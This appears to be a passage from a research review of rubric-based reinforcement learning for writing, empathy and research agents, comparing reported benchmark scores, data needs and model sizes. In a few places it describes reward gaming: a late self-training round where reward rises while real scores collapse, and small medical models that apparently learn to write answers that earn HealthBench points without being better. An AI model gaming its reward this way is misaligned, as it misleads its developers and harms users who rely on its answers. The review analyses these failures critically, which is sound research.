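Even so, GPT-5.4 gave its own stories an average of 72.4, higher than its average for the published ones. Its stories may be better, or its grading may favor its own style. Rubric scores can't distinguish these explanations when the same kind of model writes and grades the stories.

One way to correct the judge is to use human preferences. Xia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, many of them based on human writing, and it scored 75.0% on their test. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts with more than 4,000 pairs judged by professional screenwriters. Its reward model analyzes both stories before choosing one, so it has no fixed list of criteria. Its choices matched the screenwriters' on 68% of new pairs, and the researchers used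 it to train a 72-billion-parameter story model that they report outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither reward model is accurate enough for small differences in reward to be reliable.

### Empathy over several turns

Besides its gain on the role-play test EQ-Bench 3, Rubicon improved from 68.75 to 75.00 on IQuiz-EQ, another test of emotional intelligence, and from 73.64 to 75.79 on SocialIQA, which asks about social situations. Recognizing what someone feels in a test question is easier than responding well over a long conversation, so these two results are only indirect evidence of empathy.

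Rubrics can also score a conversation one turn at a time. *Kardia-R1* (2025) trains a model for emotional support using GRPO, with criteria for emotional grounding, reasoning about the situation, and fit with the user's personality. It reports significant gains over conventional reward models in automatic and human evaluations.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and writes a new rubric for every turn, instead of scoring every reply by a fixed one. The criteria cover three kinds of empathy: understanding the person's situation, responding to their feelings, and offering help. The rubric generator must explain each weight in terms of what the person needs at that moment. For example, if a woman writes that her mother has just died, the response to her feelings should count most. If she asks two messages later how to arrange a funeral, practical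 help should count more.

A series of good turns doesn't necessarily make a good conversation. A model could respond warmly each time and still keep the person returning to the same worry, or forget something important from an earlier message. No published experiment seems to have tested how rubric-trained models affect real users over many conversations. The "dialogue" scores in writing benchmarks don't measure this. *Writer-R1* improved the smaller model's dialogue score on HelloBench, a test of long texts, and slightly lowered the larger one's, but the answers in that category average almost 2,000 words, much longer than a typical turn in a conversation.

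### Whether stories become more alike

A reward that scores each story separately has no term for variety. If the policy wrote the same excellent story eight times, every copy would get a high score. With the training objective that *Chasing the Tail* analyzes, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for an answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write a ghost story or a comedy, and the judge gives the ghost story 0.8 and the comedy 0.7. At $\beta=0.2$, the ghost story's share becomes

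$$\frac{e^{0.8/0.2}}{e^{0.8/0.2}+e^{0.7/0.2}} \approx 0.62$$

and at $\beta=0.05$ it is 0.88. A slight preference in the judge can thus remove most of the comedies.

Models already write very similar stories before any training with a rubric bank. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using five versions of the request "Write a story". Half had a lighthouse, about a quarter had a character named Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Stories with these words were rare in the training data of the one model whose data is public, but their share was higher among the stories used for preference learning (8.0%) and reinforcement learning (10.9%) than among those used for fine-tuning (3.0%).

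Other studies of open models also link the narrowing to later training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) found that the diversity of OLMo 2's writing fell at each stage after pretraining. In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continued human stories, and the versions from later stages wrote in a style that was less varied and further from professional literary fiction. The last stage in both studies used verifiable rewards, so these results concern post-training in general and not rubrics in particular.

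Rubicon's own samples suggest that rubric training did not change the stock plot. Rubicon and its base model each wrote a story from the same prompt, about a lighthouse keeper who finds a message in a bottle. Both named the keeper Elias, set the scene in a storm, put a serpent on the wax seal, and included a warning that the light is not what it seems.

Hou and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether rubric training reduces variety. They had a model judge how varied six answers to the same creative-writing prompt were. Training that temporarily showed the policy the criteria it had missed raised variety by 5.8% over the untrained 4-billion-parameter model. In the same evaluation, ordinary rubric training made the stories less coherent and worse in style. The 5.8% gain shows that rubric training need not reduce variety, but it came from a method designed to encourage exploration,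 and no human readers took part.

By contrast, when Ye and Benton trained for longer on their expert's scores, the stories eventually collapsed into a narrow set, and the researchers had to stop early. The expert scored the stories under general instructions without a rubric, so narrowing can happen even with a capable judge and no fixed criteria to exploit. There seems to be no published experiment in which human readers compare the variety of a model's stories before and after ordinary rubric training.

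Developers can also reward variety directly. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first continues pretraining on creative writing, then uses reinforcement learning with rewards for how much the stories in a group differ. The stories became more varied both in the features the reward measured and in a separate measure of meaning. But the method protects only basic quality, so a group of eight stories can be very different without any of them being good. A developer who wants both quality and variety would have to combine a group reward with a rubric and decide how much quality to give up for variety.

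## How much data and how large a model are needed

Huang and colleagues claim that about 5,000 training samples were enough to improve Rubicon on open-ended tasks, and that the trained model beats DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The table gives the scores behind both claims.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-30B-A3B (base model) | Rubicon | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.82 | 81.89 | 80.10 |
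| WritingBench | 75.65 | 80.11 | 74.08 |
| Judgemark v2 | 56.20 | 69.20 | 61.30 |
| EQ-Bench 3 | 73.35 | 79.55 | 75.60 |
| IFEval | 83.55 | 81.70 | 81.89 |
| Collie | 35.77 | 40.27 | 42.69 |
| IFScale | 54.68 | 60.79 | 60.92 |
| Average | 65.29 | 70.50 | 68.08 |

Rubicon gained 5.2 points on average and finished 2.4 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3. Without Judgemark v2, which tests how well a model grades stories rather than how well it writes them, the gain falls to 3.9 points and the lead to 1.5.

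Rubicon's remaining lead over DeepSeek-V3 comes entirely from writing and emotional intelligence. Rubicon averages 80.5 on Creative Writing v3, WritingBench and EQ-Bench 3, which is 3.9 points above DeepSeek-V3's 76.6, and about half of that gap comes from WritingBench. Rubicon trails on all three instruction-following tests, but by more than 0.2 points only on Collie. The lead also depends on who ran the tests. When Li and colleagues compared Rubicon with the later DeepSeek V3.1, Rubicon trailed on eight of nine benchmarks.

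### Reasoning and general ability

Training for warmth and style could damage other skills, so Huang and colleagues also ran five reasoning tests. The average fell slightly, from 73.80 to 73.37, with some individual scores rising and others falling.

| Test | Subject | Base model | Rubicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 77.50 | 81.67 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 70.00 | 70.83 |
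| Math500 | mathematics | 94.75 | 94.55 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 63.00 | 60.35 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | programming | 63.77 | 59.43 |

Huang and colleagues point out the gains on AIME but not the losses in science and programming. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.2 points means solving 1.25 more problems on average. The loss in programming is slightly larger and comes from a test with many more problems, so it is at least as likely to be real.

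All six of Rubicon's general-ability scores rose after training. Huang and colleagues report that the average rose from 78.16 to 78.85, but the simple average of the scores they report rose from 76.12 to 77.87, a gain of 1.75 points instead of 0.69. About 80% of the 1.75-point gain comes from IQuiz-EQ and SocialIQA, the two tests about emotions and social situations. Rubicon therefore kept its general knowledge, but the claim that it kept its reasoning ability is less well supported for science and code.

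### Thirty billion parameters against 671 billion

DeepSeek-V3 has 22 times as many parameters as Rubicon's base model, but it uses only about 11 times as many for each token. Both models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and Rubicon's base model uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion. The total determines how much memory a model needs, and the active parameters largely determine the computation per token.

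Rubicon also writes out its reasoning before it answers, whereas DeepSeek-V3 normally answers directly. If Rubicon writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token story, and DeepSeek-V3 writes only a 500-token story, DeepSeek-V3 does less than three times as much computation as Rubicon. The reasoning may also improve the story, and Rubicon's base model had this advantage before any rubric training.

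Before rubric training, the base model trailed DeepSeek-V3 by only 2.8 points on average and was ahead on WritingBench and IFEval. Training moved it ahead on average, but it lost its lead on IFEval.

A fairer test of size would give both models the same training. Nobody has trained DeepSeek-V3 on Rubicon's rubrics, but in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used one method to train several smaller models, including the one Rubicon started from. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each of 13,000 prompts. The reward combined the rubric score with an overall rating and, for prompts with checkable requirements, the results of code that checked them.

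| Model | Creative Writing v3 | WritingBench | Arena-Hard v2 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 | 70.0 | 14.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 79.8 | 76.4 | 22.0 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77.3 | 74.4 | 30.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained | 82.6 | 79.2 | 38.5 | 65.4 |

After training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on both writing tests than the 30-billion-parameter model had before training. But the larger model also improved with training and regained its lead. The gap between them shrank from 17.9 points to 2.8 on Creative Writing v3, but stayed at about 16 points on Arena-Hard, which covers more general requests. Size thus seems to matter less for these writing tests once both models have had rubric training. However, the smaller model uses all 4 billion of its parameters for every token, which is slightly more than the larger model uses.

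### What 5,000 samples leave out

A training sample in reinforcement learning is a prompt with its rubric. The policy generates the answers it learns from, so the number of samples doesn't measure how much text it learns from or how much judging the training needs. Other projects report enough detail to estimate how many answers they scored.

| Project | Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Passes through the prompts | Answers scored |
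|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Autorubric* | 321 | 8 | 5 | about 12,800 |
| *Deep Research as Rubric*, one round | 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 20,000 |
| RubricHub, medicine | about 30,000 | 8 | up to 5 | up to 1.2 million |

Huang and colleagues don't report the number of rollouts per prompt or passes over the data. With 8 rollouts and 5 passes, Rubicon's 5,000 prompts would produce 200,000 answers. At 2,000 tokens each, the policy would generate 400 million tokens, and a judge would have to process them all. Huang and colleagues call their result "token efficiency", but the term applies only to the prompts.

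The count also leaves out filtering candidates from the corpus of more than 900,000 items, writing rubrics with the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and running training comparisons before the final run. Training started from a released assistant that the Qwen team had already trained to follow instructions and reason.

The result still stands, and good prompts can be scarce even when computing power is not. But a developer who picks 5,000 prompts at random and has a model write quick rubrics for them should not expect the same gain.

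*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes how a research agent was trained, gives a more useful account of cost. The project cost about $1,700 in total, covering 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, 3 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and $180 for calls to other companies' models. An earlier agent, DR Tulu, cost more than $30,000. After 140 training steps on 9,000 examples, the cheaper agent averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks, while DR Tulu averaged 68.2 after 1,900 steps. The two projects differ in more than their rubrics, so the rubrics alone may not explain the saving.

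### A scaling law with one point

A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from a quantity such as the amount of data. The new one that Huang and colleagues suggest for large rubric banks has only Rubicon's single bank size behind it, and very different formulas fit one result equally well. For a bank of $n$ rubrics, two possibilities are

$$\text{gain} = 1.3\,\log_{10} n \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{gain} = 5.2\,\big(1-e^{-n/500}\big)$$

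Both give 5.2 points at 10,000 rubrics. At 100,000, the first predicts 6.5 and the second still predicts 5.2. If the second were right, 1,000 rubrics would have been enough for 4.5 points, and most of the bank would have been nearly useless.

No published run seems to hold the prompts fixed and vary only the size of the bank. The nearest result on data size is in mathematics, where *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports training on random subsets of 1,000 to 16,000 samples, with one pass through each. Accuracy rose with every doubling on all three competition tests. The biggest jump came between 4,000 and 8,000 samples, where the score on AIME 2025 rose from 25.6% to 33.2%. The paper suggests that the rubrics had become diverse enough by then. But the larger subsets also contained more problems and gave the policy more updates, and either could explain the jump.

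*DEEPRUBRIC* found that training beyond about one pass through its 9,000 examples brought no further benefit and sometimes made the agent worse. Training on 18,000 examples for twice as many steps raised the average score by only 1.1 points, from 68.3 to 69.4. Extra training therefore helped only when it used new examples.

For writing, the best available comparison is between Rubicon and the model that Weng and colleagues trained from the same base model. The two teams measured similar starting scores and similar gains.

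| | Rubicon | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | about 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Gain on Creative Writing v3 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Gain on WritingBench | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Change on IFEval | −1.9 | +2.1 |

The team that used more than twice as many prompts as Rubicon saw only slightly larger gains in writing. Returns may diminish after a few thousand prompts, or Rubicon's prompts and rubrics may have been better chosen. Both teams had more than 10,000 rubrics, so comparing them doesn't show how well a smaller bank would work.

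Adding training data for the judge may bring diminishing returns even sooner. Liu and colleagues found in *CDRRM* that a judge improved markedly as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, then levelled off, even with 20,000. They attribute this to the rubrics making the judge's task much simpler.

### Research agents trained on 1,000 prompts

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* makes a stronger claim about small data than Rubicon does. To write a rubric, an agent takes up to ten search steps to collect facts and common mistakes relevant to the prompt, and a model turns these findings into criteria. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 1,000 prompts and compared it with agents that had far more training data.

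| Model | Reported training examples | ResearchQA | DRBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 66.6 | 38.7 | 40.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 1,000 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| Then trained on GPT-5's rubrics | 1,000 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
| Then trained on Gemini's rubrics | 1,000 | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 25,000 | 66.1 | 37.3 | 56.0 | 71.5 |
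| Search-R1-7B | 90,000 | 63.1 | 33.6 | 39.0 | 68.0 |

Before any rubric training, the fine-tuned model already beat Search-R1 on all four tests and WebExplorer on three, having learned from 1,000 examples generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other agents were also trained on different tasks, and Search-R1 is an older model. The 25,000 and 90,000 examples are therefore weak evidence of how much data rubrics save, although the paper concludes that the gains come from the quality of the reward rather than the amount of data.

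The gain over the fine-tuned model is a cleaner measure of what rubric training added. Training with GPT-5's rubrics added 3.8 points on ResearchQA and 3.6 on DRBench, which are useful gains from 1,000 prompts. About 300 of the prompts came from the same collection as ResearchQA's test questions, though the researchers kept the test questions out of training. Only 100 of the 1,000 prompts were writing tasks, and none of the six benchmarks tests writing.

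These experiments also come closest to varying the rubrics while holding the prompts fixed. The policy scored 71.5 on MMLU-Pro with rubrics from the benchmarks and 77.5 with rubrics it had researched and written itself, but its ResearchQA score was 3 points lower with its own rubrics, at 70.2. Each version had one rubric per prompt, so the comparison shows the effect of the rubrics' source, not their number.

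In these tests, the agents searched a fixed collection of documents. When the researchers gave one of their models a live search engine, its score fell from 72.6 to 65.8 on ResearchQA and from 39.9 to 31.7 on DRBench. They did not retest the competing agents this way, so the ranking with live search is unknown.

Reusing the 1,000 prompts worked for a few rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote new rubrics for the same prompts and then trained on them. The paper counts three rounds as 3,000 examples, although they used only 1,000 different prompts. The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter model for more rounds to see when the process would break down. Its average on the three search benchmarks was 51.3 after two rounds, 51.1 after three and 22.7 after four, while its average reward rose from 0.38 to 0.50 and then 0.66. The fifth round produced no usable model. The share of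 training answers that earned either nothing or nearly full marks was an early warning sign, rising from 5% in the second round to 20% in the third, one round before the collapse. The paper recommends stopping when this share passes 15% and has more than doubled since the previous round.

### Expert criteria and cheap runs

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model for the data company Surge AI. They used about 900 expert-written prompts, mostly for business writing, scheduling and similar office work. Training raised the share of criteria the model met on held-out prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a model nearly 60 times as large, met 73.9% without this training.

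The comparison has much the same weaknesses as Rubicon's. The larger model uses only 22 billion parameters per token, about five and a half times as many as the small one, and it is an instruction model without the small one's long reasoning. The test prompts also came from the same experts and procedure as the training prompts, so the small model had been trained on this kind of task. The result comes from one training run, and Mehta and colleagues advise readers to trust the rough size of the gain more than its precise value.

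Two outside benchmarks provide better evidence. The trained model's score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests multi-turn conversations. On the part of MultiChallenge that checks whether a model still follows earlier instructions, its score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, although all the training prompts had a single turn. Keeping track of 20 requirements in one prompt may take much the same skill as remembering them over a conversation. Mehta and colleagues did not report the larger model's scores on these benchmarks, so the near-tie has been shown only on their own test.

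The 900 prompts also took a lot of work. Each has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19, or roughly 17,000 in all. A second expert reviewed each prompt. To test a criterion, its author edited an answer so that the correct verdict changed, then checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and its author had to reword it because the judge marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation.

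*Autorubric* did a small run without that effort, using 402 instruction-following prompts from AdvancedIF that came with expert criteria and keeping 81 of them for validation. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on those 81 rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30. However, *Autorubric* tested the model on the same 81 prompts at ten points during training and reported the best result, so the true gain is probably smaller.

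On newly generated answers scored by a different judge, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. The average training score also peaked in the third of the five passes and then fell. Even this tiny run needed about 95,000 verdicts, since the judge scored 12,800 answers on an average of 7.4 criteria each. The run shows that rubric training can be tried with modest resources, but it is weak evidence that 321 prompts are enough.

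### A 14-billion-parameter model and GPT-5

Li and colleagues report that their 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5's 67.2. The table also includes their 4-billion-parameter model, which they trained the same way.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, trained | Qwen3-14B, trained | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 65.1 | 69.3 | 67.2 |
| LLMEval-Med | 82.9 | 83.2 | 80.0 |
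| ResearchQA | 83.5 | 86.2 | 77.6 |
| IFBench | 45.9 | 51.4 | 37.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 54.5 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| WritingBench | 74.1 | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 43.9 | 70.4 | 84.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 48.5 | 58.5 | 85.7 |

The larger of the two small models beats GPT-5 on five of the eight benchmarks, and the 4-billion-parameter one beats it on three. Both score far below GPT-5 on GPQA-Diamond, where answers are either right or wrong. A model that does much worse than GPT-5 on science questions is unlikely to give better medical advice. It has more likely learned to write the kind of answer that earns points on HealthBench, like the model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which was trained on the same medical prompts.

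The dataset was not small either, with about 30,000 medical prompts. The fine-tuning examples came from GPT-5.1, so the small models had partly learned to imitate the successor to GPT-5, the model they outperformed. Each small model's scores also come from several versions, one trained for each domain, whereas GPT-5's scores come from one general model.

The trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.2 points higher than the trained 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench, 5.3 higher on WritingBench, and 26.5 higher on Creative Writing v3. Model size seems to matter far more for fiction than for health advice or business documents, at least as these benchmarks measure them.

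That conflicts with Weng and colleagues' results, in which a trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.8 on Creative Writing v3, within 3 points of a much larger one. Much of the disagreement existed before any rubric training, since Weng and colleagues measured 59.4 for the released Qwen3-4B assistant, while Li and colleagues measured 40.6 with reasoning switched off. If reasoning explains that difference, a small model may be able to make up for its size by planning a story before writing it. Testing Weng and colleagues' trained model with reasoning switched off would show how much of its score depends on reasoning.
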